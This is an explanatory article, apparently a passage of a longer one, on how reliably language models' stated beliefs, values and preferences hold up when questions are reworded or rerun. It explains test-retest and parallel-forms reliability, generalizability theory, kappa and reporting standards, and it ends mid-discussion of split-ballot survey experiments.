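# The Reliability of Language Model Beliefs and Values Under Rewording

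## Why one answer does not show what a model believes

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People who want to know what a model believes or values usually ask it. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for prompting a model to state a belief, value or preference. But a model may answer the same question differently when it is reworded. Psychologists and survey researchers have long seen this problem in people, and AI researchers now apply their methods to models.

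*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models on twenty moral dilemmas, including ones about assisted dying and breaking a rule for the greater good. Each prompt described a dilemma, named one course of action and asked for a yes or no. One version asked "Do you APPROVE" of the action, and the other changed only that word, to OPPOSE. A respondent with a settled view should answer yes to one and no to the other. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always answered no to both.

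To measure this, Huang subtracted the share of no answers to the "oppose" question from the share of yes answers to the "approve" question. A model that treats the two questions as opposites scores zero. Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91, so it must have said no to each question at least 91 percent of the time. The data are incomplete because Huang's scoring program could not read about a fifth of the model's replies as yes or no. The model's reasoning mode was also off in these runs. When the model wrote out its thinking before answering, the score was about −0.2.

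An auditor who asked only the first question would report that Sonnet 4.5 disapproves of these actions, but one who asked only the second would report that it has no objection to them. People seem to answer such pairs more consistently. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder in which human answers stayed fairly stable across logically equivalent versions of a dilemma, while the answers of four models did not.

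### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its input, called the prompt, includes the question, the instructions around it, and any hidden text the company or researcher has placed in front. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A program then samples one token, which means picking it according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the reply grows one token at a time.

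A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks each token. Suppose that after a yes-or-no question a model gives "no" a probability of 0.7 and "yes" a probability of 0.3. At temperature 1 the program samples from these probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature *T* above 0, it first raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 increases the probability of "no" to about 0.84, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.60. At temperature 0 the program takes the most probable token.

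A printed "no" may stand for a probability of 0.99 or of 0.55, and a reader who sees only the word cannot tell which. Running the same prompt many times and counting the answers estimates the probability, but only for that exact prompt. If a word changes, the model computes a new probability. Someone who had asked Sonnet 4.5 the "approve" question a thousand times would have gotten "no" almost every time and learned nothing about what happens with "oppose".

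### What "belief", "value" and "preference" mean here

Researchers disagree about whether anything in this process should be called a belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) start from the "significant uncertainty" over whether words like "belief" and "desire" usefully describe models, but conclude from their results that these words do usefully describe the most capable ones. Most researchers use the words in a minimal sense, without settling whether models really have beliefs or desires.

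*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) takes its definition of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. By this definition, a belief is a state that carries information about the world, separate from any motive. Dennett gives the example of a raccoon. Someone may refuse to say that the raccoon believes something and call its state a "registration" instead, but they will still predict its behaviour just as they would if they called the state a belief.

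Studies of language models usually treat a value as a stance for or against something. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) defines value consistency as the degree to which a model's stance stays the same across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, question formats and languages.

A preference is a tendency to choose one kind of option over another. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In that study, a model had a "preference for the young" if, across tens of thousands of invented accidents, it spared a group more often when its members were young than when they were old.

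All three definitions describe a pattern across many answers. So even on the least demanding reading, a single answer is at most one piece of evidence for a belief, a value or a preference.

### Early tests with paraphrases

The first systematic tests concerned facts. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built 328 sentence patterns covering 38 relations, such as where a person was born or which network first showed a television series. They had models fill in the blank in "Homeland premiered on ..." and again in "Homeland originally aired on ...", then checked whether the two completions agreed. They scored accuracy separately.

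The models were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are small by today's standards. Between 50 and 61 percent of the pairs agreed, depending on the model, even though Elazar and colleagues made the task easier by limiting the models to a list of plausible answers. Agreement was higher on facts that a model got right with at least one wording. For the larger version of BERT, it was 65 percent on those facts and 48 percent on the rest.

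Hase and colleagues used the same measure to test for belief. If a model believes that vipers are vertebrates, it should give the same answer however the claim is worded, and its other answers should agree with what follows from the claim, such as that a viper has a brain. Models with about 100 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored under 70 percent on paraphrases and unevenly on the logical consequences. The researchers concluded that such models have belief-like qualities "to only a limited extent".

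*Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) introduced the word "reliability" to this research. It used paraphrased versions of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Psychologists then brought in the related vocabulary. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review for psychologists, sorts the known instabilities of models into categories that the field has long used for questionnaires and tests.

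### Reliability and validity

Those headings come from classical test theory, which goes back to work by Charles Spearman in 1904. Its basic statement is short:

observed score = true score + error

The observed score is what a respondent got on one occasion. The true score is the average the respondent would get over all acceptable repetitions of the measurement, and the error is the difference between the two. The term "true" is slightly misleading, because the true score need not be correct or correspond to anything inside the respondent.

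The true score also depends on which repetitions the researcher accepts. For Sonnet 4.5, it is firm disapproval if only reruns of the "approve" prompt count, and firm non-opposition if only reruns of the "oppose" prompt count. If both wordings count, the two nearly cancel, and the average falls close to the midpoint between endorsing and rejecting the action. That average may be a product of the yes-or-no format rather than a sign of indecision. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words, they committed to one course of action in 97.5 percent of replies.

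Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores rather than error. The variation has to be between the things the study is trying to tell apart, which are people in a personality test and often questions in a study of one model. In such a study, the researcher wants to know whether the model really supports one policy more than another or whether the difference is noise.

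Validity is whether a measure captures what its makers say it captures, and a reliable measure can lack it. A kitchen scale that always shows 500 grams too much is reliable, but its readings are wrong. Elazar and colleagues' results include a similar case. Their comparison baseline always gave the most common answer for each relation, whatever the subject, so it was consistent across paraphrases 100 percent of the time but right 23 percent of the time.

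A language model's scores can be reliable without being valid, and no one may notice. Lin points out that the items of well-known personality questionnaires appear word for word in the text that models learn from. A model may therefore return steady scores because it has absorbed familiar associations, in which case the steadiness would not be evidence of a trait. Reliability should still be settled first, because an unreliable measure cannot be valid when error hides any relationship between the scores and what they are meant to measure.

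### Three kinds of reliability

Psychologists estimate reliability by repeating a measurement, and they distinguish what they repeat.

Test-retest reliability is the agreement between answers to the same question asked at different times. The equivalent test for a model is to run the same prompt again in a fresh session. Differences between the answers come mostly from sampling.

Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between answers to differently worded versions of the same question, and paraphrased prompts test it. In the opening case, it fails almost completely while test-retest reliability is high, so a researcher who reports only test-retest reliability can be badly misled. Wording also matters more than rerunning for models other than Sonnet 4.5. Huang also had all ten models rate actions on numerical scales, using many equivalent versions of each rating question. For the median model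 set-up, differences between versions accounted for about 90 percent of the spread in those ratings, and rerunning accounted for about 10 percent.

Internal consistency concerns answers to different questions on one theme, such as ten statements about sociability or about taxation. The questions are not paraphrases of each other, but a respondent with a definite trait or outlook should answer them consistently. Lin cites work by Sühr and colleagues in which models agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Adding up such answers still produces an extraversion score, but the score means very little.

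Reruns use identical prompts, but someone has to judge whether two paraphrases mean the same thing. "Oppose" may be stronger than "not approve", so a person with mild doubts could honestly answer no when asked whether they approve and no when asked whether they oppose. Huang treats the pair as intended opposites and calls this an operational assumption. The assumption is reasonable, and mild doubts would be unlikely to produce a score of −0.91, but every figure for parallel-forms reliability depends on a similar assumption.

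### Retesting a person and rerunning a model

People are hard to retest because they remember their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent. They also get tired or bored, and sometimes they change their minds, so a different answer reflects a real change rather than an error. Psychologists therefore wait between tests. Lin gives the example of the Big Five Inventory-2, a standard personality questionnaire with test-retest reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.84 (where 1 is perfect) over eight weeks.

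A model in a fresh session has no memory of earlier ones, so a researcher can ask it the same question a thousand times in an afternoon without memory or fatigue affecting the answers. This avoids most of the problems with retesting people, but other things can vary between sessions.

The sampling setting affects how consistent a model's answers are. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so its test-retest reliability looks close to perfect, but this is due as much to the setting as to the model. Lin adds that the settings with the highest agreement may be the least like ordinary use. Researchers can't always choose the temperature. Huang notes that some companies' reasoning models accept only the default.

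A company can also alter a model without changing its name. Between two rounds of Huang's data collection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to refuse two dilemmas about a vet that it had answered before. For this reason, Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to record the version, the date of each query, the temperature and the exact prompt. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a later run repeats the measurement or tests a different system.

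When questions share one conversation, each earlier answer becomes part of the prompt for the next, and a model that has answered that it is cautious will tend to give later answers that match. The answers agree, but they are not independent. Repeated runs don't add respondents either, and Lin warns against analysing a thousand replies from one model as if they came from a thousand people.

### What depends on the answer

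Many published claims about models are based on asking a question in only one way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) observe in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that evaluations of moral judgement tend to use a single set-up and treat the verdict as a property of the model.

A claim that a chatbot leans left may depend on how the tester happened to phrase the instruction. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a popular online test that places people on a political map. Each model's position shifted substantially across ten slightly different phrasings of the instruction.

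The same problem affects claims about a model's moral character. When Oh and Demberg replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" in the self-driving-car study with "(A)" and "(B)", the apparent preferences of one Llama 2 model reversed almost entirely. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical patient to illustrate the danger for people who take a model's advice. A model that favours doing nothing may advise letting an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled, but advise against scheduling the same operation if it is not.

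Honesty is even harder to judge, because calling a false statement a lie means claiming that the speaker believed otherwise. Smolin and Wilder note that definitions of harmful behaviour in models often depend on intent, and therefore on states like belief. If a model's apparent belief changes with the wording of the prompt used to test it, that wording will determine whether the same false statement counts as a lie or an honest mistake.

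Judgments about model welfare, meaning whether models have interests that people ought to respect, rely partly on what models report about themselves. A model may answer yes when asked whether it would rather not do a certain task. Before a company takes the task away, it would be worth also asking the model whether it would rather do it. If the model answers yes again, neither answer gives the company a reason to act.

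## How reliability is calculated, and how many wordings a claim needs

Nobody can observe a true score, so researchers estimate reliability by measuring the same things twice and checking how closely the two sets of answers agree.

### Estimating reliability from two wordings

Suppose a researcher puts 50 policy questions to a model, which answers each on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Each answer *X* is a true score *T* plus an error *E*. The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how spread out they are. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the two variances add up to the variance of the answers, and

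reliability = Var(*T*) / Var(*X*) = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*))

The researcher then asks the same 50 questions in different words. A question that got the answer *X*₁ = *T* + *E*₁ the first time now gets *X*₂ = *T* + *E*₂. Psychologists call two forms parallel if every question has the same true score on both, the errors are equally large on both, and the errors on one form are unrelated to the true scores and to the errors on the other. Covariance measures how far two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Here it is

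Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) = Cov(*T* + *E*₁, *T* + *E*₂) = Var(*T*)

because every term containing an error comes to zero. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances. Both forms have the variance Var(*X*), so that product is also Var(*X*). The correlation between the forms is therefore Var(*T*) / Var(*X*), which is the reliability.

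The assumption most likely to fail is that the errors are unrelated. Suppose both wordings contain the word "government", and this word lowers the model's support for some of the policies but not others. The two wordings then share the same errors, which the calculation counts as true score, so the reliability comes out too high. Near-identical paraphrases share more of these errors and so inflate the reliability further.

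### The ceiling on correlations with behaviour

People usually ask about a model's values because they want to predict what it will do. Let *X* be the model's stated support for each policy and *Y* a measure of its behaviour, such as how hard it works when a user asks for help promoting that policy. Both contain error. Unrelated errors add nothing to the covariance, but they do increase the standard deviations in the denominator, so the observed correlation is smaller than the correlation between the true scores:

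observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *X* × reliability of *Y*)

Psychologists call this shrinkage "attenuation". Since the true correlation cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the stated values have a reliability of 0.63 and the behaviour is measured perfectly, that maximum is 0.79. If the behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.50, the maximum falls to 0.56, and a true correlation of 0.60 will show up as about 0.34.

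A low correlation can therefore mean that a model's stated values have little to do with its behaviour, or just that one of the measures is noisy. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kovač and colleagues in which models' stated values correlated below 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task. If both measures had a reliability of 0.63, an observed correlation of 0.3 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.48. If both were nearly perfect, the true correlation would be close to 0.3. We need the reliabilities to tell which explanation is right, but researchers often don't report them. *GYROval* reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring the values or cultural orientation of models and found that only three came with statistics on whether their results replicate.

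### What the study is trying to tell apart

The example above compared questions, so the variance in the numerator was between questions. Another study might compare models, or have a model play several hundred survey respondents and compare those. Psychologists call whatever a study compares its object of measurement, and a reliability coefficient can't be interpreted unless that object is named.

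Suppose two models answer three questions, and both give 7 to the first, 4 to the second and 1 to the third, with a little noise. The reliability of these six answers is near 1 for telling the questions apart but near 0 for telling the models apart, because any difference between the models' scores is noise.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, provide a real case. They gave twelve models ten questions from international values surveys, under 30 different system prompts (instructions placed ahead of the user's question). The system prompts varied the tone and the description of the respondent, while the question itself stayed the same. They also reran one prompt ten times. For each model and question they then computed

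noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over reruns + spread over prompts) / spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so in 42 percent of cases the noise was larger than the differences between models that a researcher would want to interpret. Adding the two standard deviations overstates the noise somewhat. If the two sources are independent, their variances add, which gives a smaller total. On the other hand, some of the rerun figures for company-hosted models are too low, because Nguyen and Ahmad could not fully vary the sampling.

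A question can be reliable for comparing models even if one of them answers it inconsistently. The question of whether homosexuality is justifiable had a fairly good median ratio of 0.57, mostly because several models always gave the top score of 10. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under 25 of the 29 alternative prompts.

The coefficient also depends on how much the objects vary. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against ten-point checklists. A standard measure of internal consistency, calculated from the model's verdicts, was 0.5223. Zhu had built the answers and knew the correct verdict on every point, so he could repeat the calculation for a grader that makes no mistakes, which gave 0.5231. The 0.52 therefore mostly reflected the answers and the checklist. When Zhu ran simulations that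 kept the grader's error rate at 4.72 percent and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

The same thing happens with opinions. If a researcher asks a model only about policies it supports to much the same degree, there is little true variation, and reliability will be low even if rewording changes the model's answers no more than usual. Reliability will be high if the list runs from banning slavery to bringing it back, but we learn little from this about how the model would handle a more finely balanced question.

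When a model simulates survey respondents, reliability measures whether it gives each invented person the same answer again. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models answer two survey questions ten times for each of 340 respondents. Reliability ranged from 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini on one question to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports 0.93 for GPT-5.4 on questionnaire scores. These figures show that a model can keep its characters distinct across reruns, but they are not evidence about the model's own views. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) makes a related distinction between studies that treat a model as a single respondent and studies that treat it as a population of varied responses.

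### One model and one question

Often a claim concerns a single model and a single question, such as whether the model approves of assisted dying. There are then no models or questions to compare, so the reliability formula has no numerator. The researcher can instead report the average answer and its standard error, which estimates how much the average would change if they repeated the study with new wordings and new runs.

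Suppose a researcher writes five wordings of a claim and runs each 20 times. The model answers yes in 90, 80, 40, 90 and 50 percent of runs, so the average is 70 percent. Replies to the same wording resemble each other, so the researcher should treat the five percentages as five observations. Their standard deviation is 23.5 percentage points, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 10.5 points. Treating all 100 replies as independent would understate the standard error, giving √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points.

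With only five observations, a 95 percent interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side of the mean (the multiplier comes from Student's *t* distribution). Here it runs from about 41 to 99 percent, which is too wide to show whether the model says yes more often than no. If further wordings varied as much as these, narrowing the margin to ten points would take about 24 wordings. Running the original five another thousand times would barely narrow it.

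### Splitting the error by source

Classical test theory combines all measurement error into a single term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, separates that error by source, so researchers can work out which kind of repetition would reduce it most.

Take a study in which one model answers many questions, every question appears in every wording, and the researcher runs each combination several times. "Every wording" here means a set of templates, such as "Do you support ...?" and "Is it a good idea to ...?", that the researcher applies to all the questions. Each answer is then a sum:

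answer = overall average + question effect + wording effect + question-by-wording effect + run effect

The researcher wants to know the question effect, which is how far the model's support for this policy, averaged over wordings and runs, is above or below its average support for all the policies. The wording effect is a shift that one template causes in every answer, such as when "Do you support" raises every score. The question-by-wording effect is how much a template raises some answers and lowers others after the wording effect is removed. The run effect is the difference between runs with an identical prompt, plus anything the other terms don't explain.

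Each effect has its own variance, called a variance component. The values below are invented, and they add up to 1 for convenience.

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Questions | 0.60 |
| Wordings | 0.05 |
| Question-by-wording | 0.20 |
| Runs | 0.15 |

A researcher who asks all the questions in one wording and then reruns the identical prompts will find that the two sets of answers correlate highly. The wording's specific effect on each question repeats in the second run, so it counts as true score. Any effect the wording has on all questions equally doesn't change the correlation. Same-wording retest reliability is therefore (0.60 + 0.20) / (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.15) = 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84.

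If the second set of answers comes from a different wording, only the question effect repeats, so the correlation is 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63. The model and questions are the same in both cases, but the first coefficient describes this one wording, while the second describes all the wordings the researcher would have accepted.

Averaging over *w* wordings with *r* runs of each reduces the error, but not evenly:

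relative error variance = question-by-wording / *w* + runs / (*w* × *r*)

Adding wordings shrinks both error terms, but adding runs of the same wording shrinks only the last term. With five runs of one wording, the error is 0.20 + 0.03 and the reliability is 0.60 / 0.83 = 0.72. Even with unlimited runs the 0.20 remains, so reliability can't rise above 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Five wordings run once each also take five runs in total, but the error falls to 0.04 + 0.03 and the reliability rises to 0.60 / 0.67 = 0.90.

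An older formula confirms the last figure. Charles Spearman and William Brown published it separately in 1910. It predicts the reliability of an average of *k* parallel forms from the reliability *ρ* of one form:

reliability of the average = *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With *k* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.63, the formula gives 3.16 / 3.53 = 0.90. It can also be used to find how many wordings a target reliability requires. With these components, 0.80 requires three wordings and 0.95 requires twelve. Psychologists use the same formula for the internal consistency of a questionnaire, with the average correlation between items as *ρ*. Zhu's ten checklist points had an average correlation of 0.098, for which the formula gives 0.52, very close to the coefficient he calculated directly.

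### Relative and absolute error

So far the wording effect of 0.05 has played no part, because it leaves the order of the questions unchanged. It does matter to anyone who cares about the level of the answers, for example whether the model supports a policy at all or scores above 4 on the scale. For such claims the error has an extra term:

absolute error variance = relative error variance + wordings / *w*

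The generalizability coefficient is based on relative error, and the dependability coefficient is based on absolute error. Their values for the invented figures are as follows.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Prompts per question | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
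| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Two wordings run once each do better than one wording run forever.

The gap between the two columns is small here, but it can be large when a claim is about a model's average over many questions, such as "this model leans left". If the researcher asks 50 questions in one wording, the variance of the average is 0.60/50 + 0.05 + 0.20/50 + 0.15/50 = 0.069. The wording effect makes up only 5 percent of the variance in single answers but 72 percent of the variance in the average, because adding questions shrinks every term except this one. A longer questionnaire therefore makes the result look more precise without correcting the template's bias.

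A high correlation between answers to two wordings can hide a substantial effect of rewording. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models a 62-item political questionnaire in its official wording and in a paraphrase. Across all models and items, answers to the two versions correlated at 0.92 to 0.94, depending on the language. Yet with the official wording, GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further right on the economic axis in one language than in another, and with the paraphrase this difference disappeared. Differences between models and between items also raise the correlation, because it pools them.

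### Which repetitions count

The true score depends on which repetitions count, so the researcher has to choose them before calculating anything. In the example, 0.84 is the right figure for a claim about answers to one wording, because that wording is fixed. For a claim about the model's view of a policy, the right figure is 0.63, because the wordings are a random sample of all the ways someone could have asked.

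*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) shows how much this choice matters in a related setting. Seven AI models graded writing by 30 students of Chinese. Reliability was 0.54 for stories and 0.65 for emails when it measured only whether another AI grader would rank the students similarly on the same writing task. When the calculation also allowed the task to vary, the same grades gave 0.39 for stories and 0.29 for emails. Reliability fell more for emails because the students' ranking depended heavily on which email they had to write.

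Treating wordings as a random sample assumes that they all ask the same thing, which has to be checked separately. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with several versions of the instructions. Across four versions, wording accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance in the average score. A fifth version didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before reaching an answer. Messing excluded that version, but if he had included it and marked the cut-off replies as wrong, wording would have accounted for 70 percent of the variance.

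### Flip rate, intraclass correlation and kappa

Published studies rarely report variance components. Most use one of three simpler statistics.

The flip rate is the share of answers that change category when the prompt changes. It is easy to understand, but it has to be compared with the noise floor, which is the share of answers that change when the same prompt is run again. For example, a model that says yes with a probability of 0.7 on every run will give different answers on two runs of the same prompt 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A flip rate of 42 percent between two wordings would then be no evidence that the wording had an effect.

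The flip rate also ignores the size of a change. Claude Sonnet 4.6's numerical answer on homosexuality changed under 86 percent of the alternative prompts, but usually by a small amount. The standard deviation of its answers was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale. On a yes-or-no question at temperature 0, a rewording that moves the probability of yes from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't flip the answer, but one that moves it from 0.51 to 0.49 does.

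The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is a reliability coefficient with several versions. It is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between the objects rather than between repeated measurements of the same object. In the invented example, with one run of each wording, the ICC for consistency across wordings is 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63. The ICC for absolute agreement includes the wording effect in the total variation, so it is 0.60 / 1.00 = 0.60. Across reruns of one wording, the ICC is 0.84. A reported ICC of 0.84 is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also names the objects, the kind of repetition and the version.

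Cohen's kappa is for categories such as yes and no. It compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that would arise by chance if each form kept its overall share of yes answers but distributed them at random:

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings and says yes to 90 of them each time. It says yes to both wordings of 85 questions, no to both wordings of 5, and gives different answers on the other 10. Raw agreement is 90 percent. But with 90 percent yeses in each wording, the answers would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of questions, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The noes are the informative answers here, and only five of the ten questions that got a no in the first wording also got one in the second.

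If the model had said yes to half the questions in each wording, chance agreement would have been 50 percent, and the same 90 percent raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on which questions are selected, as reliability does, and a low value may come from a list where most questions get the same answer. Kappa is best reported with the raw agreement and the share of yes answers.

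*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested moral dilemmas in five paraphrases. Pairs of paraphrases agreed 81 percent of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that handles more than two forms, was 0.56, which is only moderate by a common rule of thumb. Answers can also vary when nothing is reworded. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), which gave 50 models a large set of questionnaires, three items appeared twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched in 70.5 percent of cases and correlated at 0.55.

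### How large the wording component is in published studies

The fullest introduction to these methods for language models is *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, November 2026), a tutorial for linguists who use models to grade learners' English. In its worked example, three models grade 120 written requests for a deadline extension, using four wordings of the grading instructions and five runs of each. Kishore simulated all the data with variances he chose himself, so the example shows how to do the arithmetic but is not evidence of how large those variances are in any actual model.

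In the simulation, reruns of one model with one wording agree very well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.93. Many studies would report only that figure. But when Kishore treats wordings and models as sources of error, the reliability of one grade is 0.74, or 0.67 if the level of the grade matters. Five runs raise the 0.74 only to 0.78. Four wordings with one model raise it to 0.84, and two wordings with each of two models raise it to 0.88. Both designs use fewer calls than the five runs.

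Kishore also gave the simulated models a bias that none of these coefficients can detect. They give higher grades to longer texts than human graders do, by 0.23 points on a six-point scale for each standard deviation of length. Because all the models do this under every wording, the bias counts as true score and raises reliability. A tendency to agree with any statement would also raise reliability in a study of opinions, unless some wordings reversed the statement.

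Estimates of the wording component from real data vary widely, partly because studies define "prompt" and "share of variance" differently.

Messing's data on safety ratings are at the low end. Three models judged whether 141 chatbot replies were safe, under five wordings of the instructions. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the variance, and the choice of judge for 43.8 percent. Wording still mattered, because its effect differed between judges, and that difference accounted for another 12.4 percent. These percentages are shares of the variance in the average score over all the replies, prompts and runs. They don't apply to a single answer, because averaging shrank some components much more than others.

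Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, found a much larger component. They asked twelve models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. Prompts explained 36 percent of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4 percent of the variance in how many ideas the models produced. Reruns explained 11 percent of the variance in originality and 34 percent of the variance in the number of ideas. But only some of the ten prompts were minor variations, such as a rephrasing or added typing errors. Others told the model to adopt a creative persona or to avoid obvious ideas, which ought to change originality, so the 36 percent is not an estimate of the effect of paraphrasing.

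Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had sixteen models rate maths lessons from transcripts and compared the ratings with how much the pupils later learned. Model and prompt choice together accounted for only 15 percent of the error. The prompts again differed in strategy. Most of the error was common to all the models, so averaging over models and prompts would not have removed it. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered test questions with typos, padding and paraphrases that left the correct answer unchanged. According to Messing, these changes, by contrast, explained nearly half of the variance in performance.

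Nearly all of this work studies models as raters, problem solvers or writers, and there is no strong reason to expect the same figures when a model states its own values. A model grading a text has a rubric, and an exam question has a correct answer. A question about assisted dying comes with neither, so its wording may influence the model's answer more.

The few results on models' own answers only partly support this. In Huang's moral dilemmas, wording mattered far more than rerunning. Didenko and colleagues cite a model by Žatuchin in which going from 1 run to 20 raised the generalizability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, as would be expected if most of the error came from sources other than run-to-run variation. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), on preferences between countries, found that rewording moved the rankings only about a third as much as changing the model's deployment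 context. A researcher who averages over ten paraphrases in one context may therefore still miss the largest source of variation.

In these studies, adding only reruns is rarely a good use of a budget, and no published figure can safely replace a pilot study. A pilot might use ten questions, five wordings and three runs, which is 150 prompts. The researcher uses it to estimate the variance components, then puts them into the formulas above to choose the numbers for the main study. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, uses this procedure to decide whether an audit needs more runs or more models. A study also has to name its object of measurement, because that determines which variance counts as error. This protocol is designed to distinguish between prompts, so it treats variance between them as signal, while most other studies treat it as error.

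A pilot with few wordings gives only a rough estimate of the wording component. In Kishore's simulation with four wordings, the estimate was 0.053, with a 95 percent interval from 0.016 to 0.996. He recommends six to ten paraphrases that experts have already checked for equivalence.

### What to report

Anyone who reports that a model believes or values something should state how many wordings they used, how many times they ran each, and the standard error, calculated from the variation between wordings as well as between runs. Messing found that the usual standard errors, which leave out variation from the choice of prompt and judge, were 53 to 70 percent too small in his studies of safety and ideology. In the invented example, the standard error for the answer to one question appears to be √(0.15 / 5) = 0.17 when calculated only from five runs of a single wording. Including the variation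 between wordings raises it to √(0.05 + 0.20 + 0.15 / 5) = 0.53, about three times as large.

A researcher who reports a reliability coefficient should name the objects measured and state what was repeated. Following Zhu, they should also state how much the objects varied, since the coefficient depends on that. Besides the model, settings and prompts mentioned earlier, Kishore's checklist includes how the researcher established that the wordings were equivalent, every variance component with its interval, and which sources of variance the researcher treated as fixed. Lin adds that the researcher should choose in advance the unit of analysis and a rule for when to stop collecting data, so that they can't keep adding wordings until the answer suits them.

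Refusals need separate treatment. One Llama model in Nguyen and Ahmad's study refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts. Counting refusals as answers would make that model look perfectly consistent on those questions, so Nguyen and Ahmad left these cases out of the averages and reported them separately. Dropping refusals without saying so would also mislead readers, because models refuse most on the contested questions that such studies are about.

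Two sentences would be an adequate report for the model that was asked one question in five wordings: "The model answered yes in 70 percent of 100 replies (five wordings, 20 runs each), with a standard error of 10.5 points and a range of 40 to 90 percent across wordings. This does not establish that it answers yes more often than no."

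## What changing answers mean in surveys of people

Variance components show how much answers change with the wording, but not why. Survey researchers have argued for decades about the reason. Someone who gives two different answers may have no opinion, an opinion that the question measures badly, or several opinions that conflict.

### Wording experiments

Donald Rugg published the best-known wording experiment in 1941. Interviewers asked a random half of a sample of Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and asked the other half whether it should forbid them. As Frankovic recounts in *Forbid Or Allow?*, 75 percent would not allow the speeches, but only 54 percent would forbid them. Survey researchers call this design a split ballot. Because the halves are chosen at random, they should hold much the same opinions, so the 21-point gap must come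 mostly from the wording.

In a split ballot each person answers only one version, so researchers can't tell which people would have changed their answer. Rugg's figures imply that at least 21 percent of people would have said no to both questions, neither allowing nor forbidding the speeches. The share is higher if anyone would have said yes to both.

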